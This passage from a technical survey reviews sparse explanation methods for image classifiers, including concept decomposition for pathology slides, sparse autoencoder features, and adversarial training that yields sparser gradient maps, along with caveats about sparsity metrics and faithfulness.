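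Removing the search from the method lowered the ranking score on slides by only 0.9 points, but the share of slides whose top-ranked patch was tumour fell from 100% to 60%. Removing the sparse regression lowered the ranking score by 4.1 points. The search therefore finds the small details, and the regression mainly orders the rest. On ImageNet photographs, where WaFR uses no search, replacing the sparse regression worsened the deletion score by 0.048 on both networks tested but slightly improved the insertion score.

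Sometimes cross-validation selects a model with no patches or Haar coefficients. The regression part of the map then contains only the faint dense estimate that normally breaks ties, which is the difference between the average output when a patch is visible and when it is hidden. Any search results still rank first. If there are none, the viewer sees a dense map, and if the software stretches the colours to fill their range, the viewer can't tell that the regression selected nothing. Such empty selections occurred for 1.2% of images in a collection of industrial defects and 1.6% of crops from the slides. They would be easy to report next to the map.

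Danese and colleagues note that the search can also miss redundant evidence, such as two tumours when either alone is enough for the classifier's decision. The random masks sometimes hide both tumours, but only at the coarse scale of the grid.

### Selecting a network's internal filters

A map of regions shows where the evidence is but not what it is. To show what the evidence is, some researchers use the network's filters as the units of explanation. Each filter responds to a pattern, such as a type of fur, wherever that pattern occurs in the image.

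Oramas, Wang and Tuytelaars (2017), in *Visual Explanation by Interpretation*, use the lasso to find the filters relevant to each class. They run the training images through the network and record the overall strength of every filter's response, from nearly all layers. They then solve

minimise ‖XᵀW − Lᵀ‖², subject to ‖wⱼ‖₁ ≤ μ for every class j

X holds the filter responses, L holds the correct labels, and wⱼ, a column of W, holds the weights for class j. With μ = 10, the method selected 46 to 248 filters, depending on the dataset. To explain a new image, it multiplies each filter's response by its weight for the predicted class. It then traces the strongest filters back to the pixels, producing a separate heat map for each.

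Switching off the selected filters reduced the network's accuracy more than switching off the same number at random. The drop was larger when the selection could include fully connected layers, which many methods ignore. On synthetic flower pictures whose class was determined by the colour of a known part, the heat maps also overlapped with that part better than those of competing methods.

The regression, however, is fitted to predict the correct labels, not the network's outputs, so it can select a filter that indicates the class even if later layers make little use of it. The test of switching filters off partly addresses this concern, but only for the selected filters as a group. If two filters respond to nearly the same pattern, the lasso may keep either one, as it did with neighbouring voxels in brain scans.

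### Sparse concepts for microscope slides

In *Sparse concept attribution for histomorphological hypothesis generation from whole-slide classifiers*, Lazard, Bouzid and colleagues (2026) start with named concepts rather than unnamed filters. They extracted 989 terms for visible tissue features, such as "clear cytoplasm", from the captions of educational pathology videos. A vision-language model, trained to place matching images and texts close together, turns each term and each small tile of a slide into a vector of 768 numbers.

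The usual way to detect a concept is to compute the cosine similarity between its vector and the tile's. This gives a dense list, in which nearly every concept has some score. The study compares it with keeping only the 25 highest scores, and with a sparse decomposition that uses about 25 concepts per tile:

minimise ‖Cu − z‖² + 2λ‖u‖₁, with no negative entries in u

The columns of C are the concept vectors, z is the tile's vector, and u holds the amount of each concept. Lazard and colleagues trained a separate classifier on each kind of score.

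Their own method, SCOPE, explains an ordinary slide classifier without retraining it. That classifier averages the tile vectors, giving more weight to tiles that matter for the task, and applies a linear model w to the result. SCOPE decomposes the average vector once, which took 5.5 milliseconds per slide, compared with 66.5 seconds for decomposing every tile. The classifier's score, in log-odds, is then exactly

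score = Σₖ uₖ(cₖ·w) + ρ + b

Each term of the sum is one concept's contribution, b is a constant, and ρ is the part the concepts don't reconstruct. SCOPE gains this speed but loses the concepts' locations, so mapping a concept back onto the slide requires the version that decomposes each tile.

The benchmark has seven tasks, such as telling two types of lung cancer apart, from six organs, and 11 classes with a well-known appearance. For each class, a language model turned the average contributions into one to three sentences. Given a second prompt, the same model compared these sentences with a reference description, claim by claim. The resulting F1 score combines the share of correct claims with the share of reference features found.

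For the evaluation, a pathologist curated the reference descriptions, which the researchers had drawn from the medical literature. A pathologist also graded 47 explanations with the same claim-by-claim method and reviewed the explanations for types of error.

| Concept scores | F1, full benchmark | F1 from the language model, graded subset | F1 from the pathologist, graded subset |
|---|---|---|---|
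| Random concepts | 0.09 | – | – |
| Dense cosine scores | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Top 25 cosine scores | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Sparse, per tile | 0.47 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| SCOPE (sparse, whole slide) | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.44 |

The supplement labels the third row of graded explanations "Cosine+", which appears to be the top-25 method.

Dense scores did no better than random concepts, although the classifier trained on those scores was fairly accurate, with an average AUROC of 0.88 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). An accurate classifier built on named concepts can therefore still give a meaningless explanation. The pathologist's grades support the order of the methods, but for the two middle methods they are much lower than the headline figures, because the graded explanations came from a single run and a slightly different set of tasks. The pathologist's and the language model's F1 scores correlated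 at 0.87, probably partly because the differences between methods were large enough for any reasonable grader to notice.

SCOPE's F1 score was higher with 25 concepts per slide (0.48) than with a sparser set of two (0.34) or a larger set of 150 (0.36). The best number for individual classes ranged from 2 to 100.

These scores measure agreement with textbooks, not faithfulness, so an explanation that correctly named a staining artefact would score badly.

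### Why keeping the top scores is not a sparse fit

The gap between 0.31 and 0.47 comes from correlated concepts. The number of concepts alone cannot explain it, because the top-25 scores and the sparse decomposition use about the same number.

Suppose a tile shows a lot of clear cytoplasm and a few capillaries. Let the vector for "clear cytoplasm" be (1, 0, 0), the vector for "capillaries" (0, 1, 0) and the tile's vector (1, 0.5, 0). A third concept, "clear nucleus", is absent from the tile, but its vector, (0.8, 0, 0.6), is similar to that of "clear cytoplasm". The similarity scores, before division by the vectors' lengths, are 1 for clear cytoplasm, 0.8 for clear nucleus and 0.5 for capillaries. Keeping the two highest-scoring concepts therefore includes the absent one and misses the capillaries.

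The sparse decomposition with λ = 0.1 gives weights of 0.9 for clear cytoplasm, 0.4 for capillaries and zero for clear nucleus. Once clear cytoplasm is in the sum, only (0.1, 0.1, 0) of the tile's vector remains unexplained, and the overlap between this remainder and clear nucleus is 0.08, below the threshold. Cosine scores count the same evidence in full for each similar concept, whereas the sparse fit divides it among them. If all the concept vectors were at right angles to each other, both methods would select the same concepts, much as the lasso and a simple ranking do for LIME's independent superpixels.

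The benchmark results fit this account, since the sparse decomposition outperformed the top 25 mainly by finding more of the reference features, not by producing fewer false positives. Lazard and colleagues also tested 200 concepts by comparing image patches with and without each one. For each tested concept, an average of 83.0 concepts distinguished the two sets of patches when cosine scores were used, and most of these were probably wrong. With the sparse decomposition, the average was 1.9.

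A sparse fit can also select the wrong concept. If the vector for "clear nucleus" were (0.96, 0.28, 0), so that it leaned towards capillaries, the best solution would be 0.96 for clear nucleus, 0.13 for capillaries and zero for clear cytoplasm. Clear nucleus is absent, but its vector reproduces part of both concepts that are present, so the fit needs less total weight. In the patch experiment, sparse scores were worse than cosine scores at detecting the tested concept itself, with an average AUROC of 0.58 compared with 0.73.

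### What the concepts leave out, and what they are called

The term ρ in SCOPE's formula measures how much of a decision the concepts don't explain. When Lazard and colleagues dropped it, the average AUROC fell only from 0.95 to 0.93, but the AUROC for identifying one molecular type of breast cancer fell from 0.92 to 0.86. In some tasks, dropping ρ also shifted the scores enough to change many decisions at the usual cut-off. A list of concepts for a slide should therefore include the size of ρ, because if ρ is larger than the concepts' contributions, the main reason for the decision may not be on the list.

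Concepts can have the wrong names even when the reconstruction is perfect. The most common error the pathologist found was a concept that doesn't belong in the organ, such as a skin feature in another tissue. Some of these errors come from the vision-language model, which gives "clear nucleus" and "corps ronds" (a type of abnormal skin cell) almost identical vectors. Replacing the model with either of two alternatives lowered SCOPE's F1 score from 0.50 to 0.27 or 0.22, though all three models supported accurate classifiers. The list of terms also has gaps, and adding the missing reference terms raised the share of reference features found by 8 points.

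### Maps from sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder learns its own features rather than using a fixed vocabulary. It is a small network that turns a classifier's internal activations into a longer list of features, most of which should be zero, and reconstructs the activations from that list. It is a form of sparse coding that uses one pass through an encoder instead of a separate optimisation for each input.

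Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, applied one to a classifier that recognised 70 families of aircraft with 92.2% accuracy. The classifier's last stage describes each image by a 7 by 7 grid, with 768 activations per cell. The autoencoder converts each cell into 8,192 features by solving

minimise (mean squared reconstruction error) + 0.01 × (mean feature value)

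Every feature then has its own 7 by 7 map. Of the eight features Sharma chose for testing, one responded mainly to the windows of business jets and another to the struts between a biplane's wings.

For each feature, Sharma took the 50 grid cells where it was strongest and blurred the 3 by 3 block of cells around each one. The predicted class changed in 22.0% of cases, compared with 4.5% for random blocks. The selected blocks evidently mattered more than average, but a random block may contain mostly sky, so blurring a different part of the aircraft would have been a stricter control.

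Setting a feature to zero everywhere in the grid never changed the prediction. It lowered the score of the correct class by 0.098 on average, whereas blurring the 3 by 3 block lowered it by 4.5. So a feature's map can mark an area the classifier relies on even though the feature itself contributes little. The area contains many other features, so reading the map as "the classifier recognised this plane by its windows" would claim too much. Removing related features together would test whether the classifier relies on them jointly.

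The autoencoder reproduced 99.78% of the variance in the activations. This figure counts all variation equally, so the missing 0.22% could include a detail that separates two similar aircraft. It also doesn't measure sparsity, and Sharma does not report how many features are active in a typical cell. The published formula sets no limit on the decoder's weights, so training can lower the penalty by rescaling, without activating fewer features. The condition in sparse PSA prevents this.

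Naming features is harder than with SCOPE, because someone has to look at each feature's strongest examples and guess what they have in common. The feature that Sharma describes as rear landing gear also responded to engines, and all 50 of its strongest examples were Boeing 737s, so "part of a 737" might be as good a name. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) points out that such examples are ambiguous when several features respond in the same places, as texture and colour often do. Its method changes the activations along one feature's direction and reconstructs the image, so that people can see what the feature alters instead of guessing from where it responds.

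## Can a classifier be trained so that its gradient maps come out sparse?

Most of the methods so far look for a sparse explanation of a classifier that has already been trained. Developers who control the training can instead try to produce a classifier whose simple gradient map is sparse, either by adding a penalty on the map to the training loss or by adversarial training, which has a similar effect.

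### Penalties on gradients and attributions

In 1992 Drucker and Le Cun trained networks to keep both their error and its rate of change small, a method they called double backpropagation. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, revived the idea as a defence against attacks:

minimise loss + λ × ‖∇loss‖²

Here ∇loss is the gradient of the training loss with respect to the pixels. They tested the penalty on three collections of small images: MNIST digits, house numbers from street photographs, and the letters of notMNIST. They wanted smooth gradients with few extreme values rather than sparse ones. For the gradient (0.5, −0.2, 0.1), the squares are 0.25, 0.04 and 0.01, so 83% of the penalty comes from the largest entry. Shrinking that entry therefore lowers the penalty most, and removing the small ones makes little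 difference.

The argument for changing the classifier rather than the map applies to sparse maps too. Attackers use the raw gradient to find changes to an image that fool a classifier. A saliency method that smooths away the background may hide that the classifier is sensitive to it.

*Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (2018) describes using gradient penalties to make networks predict for specific reasons. In this approach, someone marks in advance the features that should not matter, and the penalty applies only to those. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, removed the need for such marks. Their attribution priors penalise a general property of the map, such as roughness or density:

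minimise loss + λ × Ω(attribution map)

The map averages integrated gradients over many baselines from the training data, so black pixels no longer automatically get zero attribution. One random baseline per image was enough during training.

For images, Erion and colleagues used a total variation penalty, which makes maps smooth rather than sparse. The penalty lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 93% to 85%, but the network trained with it was more than twice as accurate as the ordinary one on very noisy images.

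They tested their sparsity penalties on medical records instead. The task was to predict from 118 values whether a patient would be alive ten years later, with only 100 patients for training. They penalised a low Gini index of the average absolute attributions, and compared this with several other penalties, including the L1 norm of the gradients. The Gini penalty gave the sparsest and most accurate networks over 200 random samples of patients. The L1 penalty did poorly on both measures.

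Erion and colleagues give two reasons why the L1 norm can fail. A feature with a small gradient may still affect the output strongly, as in the flat regions described earlier. Penalizing the L1 norm also favors a small total, however it is distributed across features. One feature with a weight of 1 has an L1 norm of 1, while 100 features with weights of 0.005 each have one of only 0.5, although the second set is completely dense.

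Their result does not transfer directly to photographs. The Gini penalty applies to an average over all patients, which works because "age" means the same thing in every record. The same pixel can show different things in different photographs unless the images are aligned.

### Why adversarial training acts like an L1 penalty

In the most common form of adversarial training, an attacker may change each pixel by at most ε. Let g be the gradient of the loss. A small change δ to the image changes the loss by about

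δ·g = Σᵢ δᵢgᵢ

Each pixel contributes separately to this sum, so the attacker raises the loss most by adding ε to every pixel with a positive derivative and subtracting ε from every pixel with a negative one. Each pixel then contributes ε|gᵢ|, and the total is ε times the L1 norm of g.

For the gradient (0.5, −0.2, 0.1) and ε = 0.1, the worst change is (0.1, −0.1, 0.1). It raises the loss by 0.05 + 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.08, which is 0.1 times the L1 norm of 0.8. Training on the altered images therefore approximately solves

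minimise loss + ε × ‖∇loss‖₁

Whether training against an attacker favours sparse gradients depends on how the attacker's changes are limited. If the Euclidean length of a change can be at most ε, the attacker's best choice is to move along g, which raises the loss by ε times the Euclidean length of g, or about 0.055 in the example. That length is a group norm with the entire image as one group, so penalising it shrinks the gradient as a whole but does not favour zeros within it.

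The accuracy of the approximation depends on how quickly the gradient changes. Gong and colleagues show that if the gradient changes by at most λ per unit of distance, the error is at most λ/2 times the squared length of δ. That length can be considerable even when no single pixel changes much. For example, an ImageNet photograph has 150,528 colour values, and changing each by 0.01 gives δ a length of about 3.9.

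The penalty also applies to the gradient of the loss, not of the class score. With the usual cross-entropy loss, this gradient equals the gradient of the true class's probability divided by the negative of that probability, so the two maps are zero in the same places. (Gong and colleagues' printed formula multiplies by the probability instead of dividing, which makes little difference when the probability is close to 1.) The gradient of the raw class score can have a different pattern, because the loss also depends on the other classes' scores.

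### The one-layer case

For a network with one layer, the link to the L1 norm is exact. Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, consider two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, and a loss of the form ℓ(−y w·x), where ℓ is convex and never decreases. The worst-case loss under a per-pixel limit is then

ℓ(ε‖w‖₁ − y w·x)

Their theorem describes how one step of adversarial training changes the weights on average. Define the strength a of a feature as half the difference between its average values in the two classes. Suppose the feature is independent of the others within each class and its weight has the correct sign. The size of the weight then changes on average by at most

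c × (|a| − ε)

where c is a non-negative number that is large while the classifier still makes large errors. If ε is 0.1, the weight of a feature with strength 0.05 shrinks, while that of a feature with strength 0.3 can grow. In ordinary training ε is zero, so even the weak feature's weight can grow. A weight with the wrong sign shrinks in both kinds of training, but faster in adversarial training.

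A weight that is exactly zero instead changes by c × a on average, whatever the value of ε. A weak feature's weight therefore starts to grow and training then pushes it back, so it may hover near zero without staying at exactly zero. The theorem also describes a single average step, not the finished classifier.

In a one-layer network, sparse weights give a sparse map. The integrated gradients are proportional to the weights multiplied by the difference between the image and the baseline, so every zero weight gives a zero in the map.

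### Sparse weights and sparse maps

Chalasani and colleagues then tested whether the effect also occurs in deep networks, and whether an ordinary L1 penalty on the weights would work as well. The table gives changes relative to ordinary training, with sparsity measured by the Gini index of integrated gradients. The first three rows are convolutional networks for images, and the last two are one-layer models for tabular data on mushrooms and emails.

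| Data | Gini gain, adversarial | Accuracy loss, adversarial | Gini gain, L1 on weights | Accuracy loss, L1 on weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.06 | 0.8% | 0.004 | 0.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.06 | 4.7% | 0.008 | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.081 | 0.57% | 0.022 | 1.51% |
| Mushroom | 0.06 | 2.5% | 0.06 | 2.6% |
| Spambase | 0.17 | 0.9% | 0.15 | 0.1% |

The two methods did about equally well on tabular data, but adversarial training made the image maps much sparser than the L1 penalty did. It had the same advantage on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST with DeepSHAP, another attribution method. The gains for MNIST may look small partly because most of each digit image is black, which makes even an ordinary network's integrated gradients fairly sparse.

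The difference between the image and table results makes sense given how the gradient depends on the weights. In a one-layer model, the weights are the gradient, up to a constant. In a deep network, the derivative for each pixel is a sum over many paths, and removing some weights usually leaves many of those paths intact. A convolutional network also applies the same small filters across the whole image, so setting a filter weight to zero cannot remove the gradient from one region alone. Adversarial training penalises the whole sum, which is what the map shows.

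### Choosing the attack to shape the map

Gong and colleagues generalise the argument. Instead of a strict limit, they charge the attacker a cost h(δ) for each change:

minimise the average of max over δ of [loss(x + δ) − h(δ)]

To the same approximation as before, this equals the ordinary loss plus a penalty h* on its gradient, where

h*(g) = max over δ of [δ·g − h(δ)]

This h* is the Fenchel conjugate of h, a standard construction in convex analysis. For a convex penalty h, the conjugate of h* is h again, so one can choose the penalty and calculate the attack that produces it.

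| Attacker's limit or cost | Resulting penalty on the gradient |
|---|---|
| Each pixel changes by at most ε | ε × L1 norm |
| Each patch changes by a Euclidean length of at most ε | ε × group norm |
| Changes up to ε₁ are free, and larger ones cost (excess)²/(4ε₂) per pixel | ε₁ × L1 norm + ε₂ × sum of squares (elastic net) |

For a patch with gradient (0.3, 0.4) and ε = 0.1, the worst change is (0.06, 0.08). It raises the loss by 0.05, which is ε times the gradient's length of 0.5. For the elastic net, suppose one pixel has gradient 0.5, with ε₁ = 0.1 and ε₂ = 0.05. The attacker changes the pixel by 0.15, which raises the loss by 0.075 and incurs a penalty of 0.0125. The difference, 0.0625, equals 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.5².

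The same method can push gradients towards areas chosen by people. Gong and colleagues used recordings of where bird experts looked in photographs. A strong penalty weighted by the gaze data raised the overlap between the top 5% of the gradient map and the top 5% of the gaze map from 33.4% to 50.6%, but accuracy fell from 67.6% to 65.0%. A squared penalty without the gaze weights did not increase the overlap.

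### What happened on Imagenette

Gong and colleagues ran their main experiments with EfficientNet-B0 networks on Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes. They scored the maps with DiffROAR, which tests whether the highest-ranked pixels are more useful for classification than the lowest-ranked ones. Higher values are better in every column.

| Penalty on the gradient | Gini index | DiffROAR | Accuracy |
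|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 0.465 | 1.81% | 89.0% |
| L1, ε = 0.01 | 0.567 | 2.95% | 90.5% |
| L1, ε = 0.05 | 0.620 | 2.12% | 84.1% |
| L1, ε = 0.10 | 0.655 | 1.97% | 78.9% |
| Group norm, ε = 0.10 | 0.501 | 2.57% | 86.8% |
| Group norm, ε = 0.50 | 0.492 | 1.32% | 87.6% |
| Group norm, ε = 1.00 | 0.527 | 0.40% | 83.8% |
| Elastic net, ε₁ = 0.01, ε₂ = 0.05 | 0.574 | 3.24% | 87.7% |
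| Elastic net, ε₁ = 0.05, ε₂ = 0.05 | 0.618 | 2.11% | 84.7% |

The network with the sparsest maps was the least accurate one tested, and its DiffROAR score was barely above that of ordinary training. A mild elastic net gave the best DiffROAR score, and the weakest L1 penalty gave the best accuracy. A weak sparsity penalty improved the DiffROAR score, but a stronger one removed most of the gain. The group norm has a low Gini index partly because it leaves the pixels within a patch dense, but this does not explain why its DiffROAR score fell so far as the penalty grew.

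An experiment with artificial images suggests that a strong penalty removes weaker evidence from the map. The images contained regions that distinguished the classes, regions that only showed where the object was, and background. Adversarial training with the L1 penalty raised the share of distinguishing pixels that the map found from 44% to 65%, and the share of marked pixels that were correct from 16% to 31%. But when the regions that only showed the object's location were also counted as correct, the share of correct pixels that the map found fell from 9.9% to 6.4%.

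Training directly on the penalty did not work as well. When Gong and colleagues added the norm of the gradient to the ordinary loss, the maps had no clear structure, which they attribute to the difficulty of optimising the combined objective. Another possible reason is that a direct penalty only restricts the slope at the training image, so the slope can be small there but large nearby. Adversarial training evaluates the loss some distance from the image. Training on images with random noise also gave cleaner maps than ordinary training, but noisier ones than adversarial training.

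The L1 theory doesn't explain every result. Multi-step attacks should find a higher loss than one-step attacks, and so enforce the limit more strictly. But they gave less sparse maps than one-step attacks with the per-pixel limit, and sparser maps with the elastic net.

### Fidelity and stability

Gong and colleagues argue that their approach avoids the loss of fidelity from making a map sparse afterwards. The loss of more than 82% in their illustration was an extreme case. On average, simple sparsification lowered the pixel-removal score by 3% after 20 removal steps, 19% after 50 and 36% after 100. Sparse MoreauGrad lost 11%, 32% and 46% relative to SmoothGrad, and Sparsified SmoothGrad lost between 18% and 25%. The loss from simple sparsification would grow like this if the marked pixels run out and the remaining pixels are removed in an arbitrary order.

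Their own networks show no loss on this comparison, but only because it measures the difference from the simple gradient, which is the map they use. They did not compare absolute scores across networks, since these also depend on each network's confidence.

The stability results are more informative. Gong and colleagues trained pairs of networks from different random starting weights, with about 10% of the training images exchanged. The two networks' maps of the same photograph were more alike after adversarial training than after ordinary training, and the elastic net did best. Sparsified SmoothGrad also scored well on SSIM in this test, but that score is misleading, as explained earlier. Under deliberate attack, the adversarially trained networks' maps also changed less than the post-processed maps of ordinary networks.

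As a check, the researchers shuffled the training labels so that there was nothing to learn. The adversarially trained network then gave the same output for every image, and its gradient maps were zero everywhere. They took this as evidence that the maps depend on the relationship between images and labels. The result also means an empty map can come from a classifier that has learned nothing.

### A theorem for two-layer networks

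Lunk and colleagues extended the theory from one layer to two. Their argument has four steps:

1. For two classes and an absolute-error loss, adversarial training minimises the ordinary loss plus ε times an extra term. This term is the largest harmful change in the output within the attack limit, divided by ε and averaged over the training images.
2. As ε shrinks, the extra term approaches the average steepness of the output. For a per-pixel limit, this is the average L1 norm of the gradient.
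3. The numbers of training images and hidden units then grow without limit, while ε and the weight decay (a standard penalty on squared weights) shrink at linked rates. With n images, for example, one can use n hidden units and set both ε and the weight decay to n^(−1/3).
4. In the limit, the ordinary loss takes priority, so the trained networks, or a subsequence of them, approach a classifier with the lowest possible expected loss. If several classifiers tie, the penalties break the tie in favour of the smallest sum of the average L1 norm of the gradient and a measure of the network's complexity.

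Breaking ties in favour of the smaller L1 norm favours gradients concentrated in a few entries. The gradients (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) have the same Euclidean length, but their L1 norms are 1 and 1.42.

Lunk and colleagues illustrate this with points on a plane. In a central square, both labels are equally likely, so the data do not determine where the class boundary should run. Ordinary training produced a winding boundary in the square. Adversarial training with a limit on the change to each coordinate produced a boundary that ran mostly parallel to the axes, so the output depended on only one coordinate at a time. When the limit was on the Euclidean length of the change, the boundary was smooth but roughly diagonal, so both coordinates mattered.

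The theorem assumes conditions far from ordinary practice. It requires two classes, one hidden layer, and weights very close to optimal, which training does not guarantee. The data must have a positive density throughout the region considered, but photographs make up a tiny part of all possible arrays of pixels. The objective matches standard adversarial training only for certain losses, which do not include the cross-entropy loss used in the experiments. A small average L1 norm encourages sparse gradients but does not guarantee any particular number of zeros in a map.

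### Measurements on larger networks

The experiments suggest that the effect extends beyond the theorem. Lunk and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with different attack limits, using five random starts for each, and analysed existing ResNet-50 networks for ImageNet. As the limit rose, the L1 norm of the gradient fell, and a larger share of its entries lay below fixed thresholds. Even with a small limit, the gradients were sparser than with ordinary training, and accuracy was similar.

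The number of entries below a threshold would be weak evidence of sparsity alone, because shrinking every entry by the same factor also raises that number. Hoyer sparseness does not depend on scale, and it rose with the attack limit on both datasets. For a two-layer network that distinguished frogs from ships, it was about 0.12 after ordinary training (with or without weight decay), 0.20 after adversarial training, and 0.22 with the objective in the theorem. The maximum is 1, so even the sparser maps were far from being limited to a few isolated pixels.

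The most useful control used a Euclidean attack limit on CIFAR-10. It also reduced the L1 norm of the gradients, but their Hoyer sparseness hardly changed, and fell as the limit rose. The per-pixel limit therefore seems to cause the sparsity, as the theory predicts, and a smaller L1 norm is not by itself evidence of a sparser map.

Few entries in the gradient maps were exactly zero, even after training with the per-pixel limit. In the ImageNet network with a limit of 1/255, most were very close to zero. These maps are therefore sparse in a looser sense than those from soft-thresholding, and how empty they look depends on how they are displayed.

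A sparse map does not show that a classification is right, either. The researchers drew gradient maps of a hummingbird photograph for the classes "goldfish" and "tennis ball", and the adversarially trained networks gave sparser and more structured maps for these wrong classes too.

### Sparser maps that follow the output less closely

Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, found a drawback to adversarial training when they measured relative output stability, which compares how much a map changes with how much the classifier's output changes (lower is better). They tried to fix this by smoothing the feature maps inside the network. After the first block of layers, they blurred each feature map, mixed the blurred maps using learned weights, and added the result to the originals.

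The table shows the results for the simple gradient. The three values in each cell are for ordinary training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with smoothing.

| Data | Gini index | Relative output stability | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.54 → 0.74 → 0.73 | 11.03 → 13.12 → 11.77 | 89.9% → 79.9% → 80.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.49 → 0.68 → 0.67 | 2.33 → 2.55 → 2.54 | 90.9% → 80.5% → 80.8% |
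| Imagenette | 0.51 → 0.53 → 0.54 | 2.74 → 2.88 → 2.77 | 96.3% → 70.8% → 66.6% |

Adversarial training made the maps sparser but worsened their output stability on all three datasets. Smoothing with a Gaussian blur recovered most of the lost stability on Fashion-MNIST and Imagenette but almost none on CIFAR-10. On Imagenette, replacing the Gaussian blur with a mean filter improved the stability value to 2.52, and a median filter improved it to 2.55, both better than ordinary training.

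A worse value does not necessarily mean that the maps vary more. Adversarial training is designed to make the output change less, so the same change in a map produces a worse value. When Bhusal and colleagues added random noise to the images and compared the maps directly, adversarial training made the maps more stable, and smoothing increased their stability further. However, they measured this with SSIM, which can give sparse maps inflated scores.

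They argue theoretically that maps are unstable where the classifier's score curves sharply, but they derive this for a one-layer network, where every gradient map is the same pattern of weights scaled by a different amount. The analysis can therefore explain why a map becomes stronger or weaker, but not why a deep network's map marks different pixels after a small change to the input.

The Imagenette row also conflicts with the results of Gong and colleagues, where a weak L1 penalty raised the Gini index by 0.10 without reducing accuracy. In the Imagenette row, adversarial training raised the index by 0.02 and lowered accuracy by 25 percentage points. The studies used different networks and attack settings, so the accuracy lost in making maps sparse evidently depends heavily on such choices.

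Bhusal and colleagues also showed maps to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision. The students rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, whether a map gave enough information to understand the decision. The averages were 2.08 for ordinary training, 2.99 for adversarial training and 3.33 with smoothing. Trust in the classification rose in the same order, from 2.02 to 3.08 and 3.14. The ordinarily trained network, whose classifications the students trusted least, was the most accurate on both datasets in the study, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10.

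### Explaining a different classifier

The main objection to this approach is that retraining produces a different classifier. A clean map from a retrained network cannot explain why a hospital's original system missed a tumour. On Imagenette, the accuracy figures imply that the ordinary and adversarially trained networks of Bhusal and colleagues disagree on at least a quarter of the test images. Even two networks with equal accuracy may classify images correctly for different reasons.

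Gong and colleagues reply that their map is still the exact gradient of the network it comes from. This answers the objection only if the retrained network is the one in use.

A stronger reply, from Ross and Doshi-Velez, is that a noisy map may reflect a fault in the classifier. If the output is sensitive to tiny changes in the background, retraining can reduce that sensitivity, whereas cleaning up the map leaves it in place. Developers who need protection against attacks may want adversarial training anyway, with sparser maps as a side benefit. Others have to decide whether maps that are easier to read are worth the lost accuracy.

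Training for a sparse map can also make the map misleading. Erion and colleagues warn that penalising gradients often changes the classifier only locally, without much effect on how it makes predictions. A network could then keep relying on the background while its gradient there is close to zero. To check for this, developers could replace the background in test images and compare how often the original and retrained networks' predictions change.

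## Is a sparser map more faithful to the classifier?

A viewer takes a zero in a saliency map to mean that the classifier did not depend on that pixel. To check whether this is true, researchers alter the image, retrain the classifier, randomise its weights or build images in which the relevant pixels are known. Sparse maps fare differently under each test, and some tests favour or penalise sparsity for reasons unrelated to the classifier.

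### What sparsity scores leave out

Simple arithmetic can raise a sparsity score without adding information. The four-pixel map (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) has a Gini index of 0.45, and squaring its entries raises the index to 0.69. Many programs rescale a map before display so that its smallest value becomes 0 and its largest becomes 1. This turns the example into (1, 0, 0, 0), whose index of 0.75 is the highest possible for four pixels. Neither step changes the ranking of the pixels, so the insertion and deletion curves stay the same. A published Gini index therefore means little unless the paper states whether the software rescaled the maps first.

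Two other measures are common. Entropy-based complexity treats each entry's share of the L1 norm, pᵢ, as a probability:

complexity = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

The Shannon entropy of a map, computed from each pixel's share of the total attribution, is 0 when one pixel has the entire total and log₂ N when all N pixels have equal shares, so a lower value means a sparser map. Effective complexity, in its simplest form, counts the entries above a threshold. These measures can rank the same two maps differently.

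| Measure | (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) | Sparser map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gini index | 0.45 | 0.50 | second |
| Hoyer sparseness | 0.61 | 0.59 | first |
| Entropy-based complexity | 1.36 | 1.00 | second |
| Entries above 0.05 | 4 | 2 | second |
| Entries above 0.2 | 1 | 2 | first |

Hoyer sparseness rates the first map as sparser because it uses the Euclidean length, which the single value of 0.7 dominates. The Gini index and the entropy give more weight to the second map's zeros.

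A fuller version of effective complexity is the smallest number of top-ranked pixels that keeps the classifier's output within a set tolerance. In the earlier cat example, where either eye is enough, a map that ranks an eye first has an effective complexity of 1, even if all its entries are non-zero. A map that marks only an irrelevant pixel has an effective complexity of at least 2, although no map could be sparser. This version therefore mixes sparsity with faithfulness.

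Sparsity scores also don't always match how clear a map looks to people. *Smaller is Better* (2025), a study of networks for vehicles, found that removing weights from a network made the outlines of pedestrians clearer in its maps without necessarily making the values sparser. Adversarial training made the maps less sparse for every attribution method in the study, the opposite of what Chalasani, Gong, Lunk and their colleagues found.

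### When most pixels tie at zero

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists several non-equivalent definitions of faithfulness, including comprehensiveness, the drop in the output when the top-ranked pixels are removed, and sufficiency, the drop when only those pixels remain. A map that marks one of the cat's eyes does perfectly on sufficiency but fails on comprehensiveness. Deletion and insertion tests extend these two measures to every number of pixels, so they require a complete ranking.

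The deletion test needs a ranking of all the pixels, which a sparse map does not provide. In a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a map with 2% non-zero entries leaves about 49,000 pixels tied at zero. If the software breaks ties by position, it deletes these pixels row by row from the top of the image. This has little effect on the score if removing the non-zero pixels has already brought the class probability close to zero, because the rest of the curve is then probably flat in any order.

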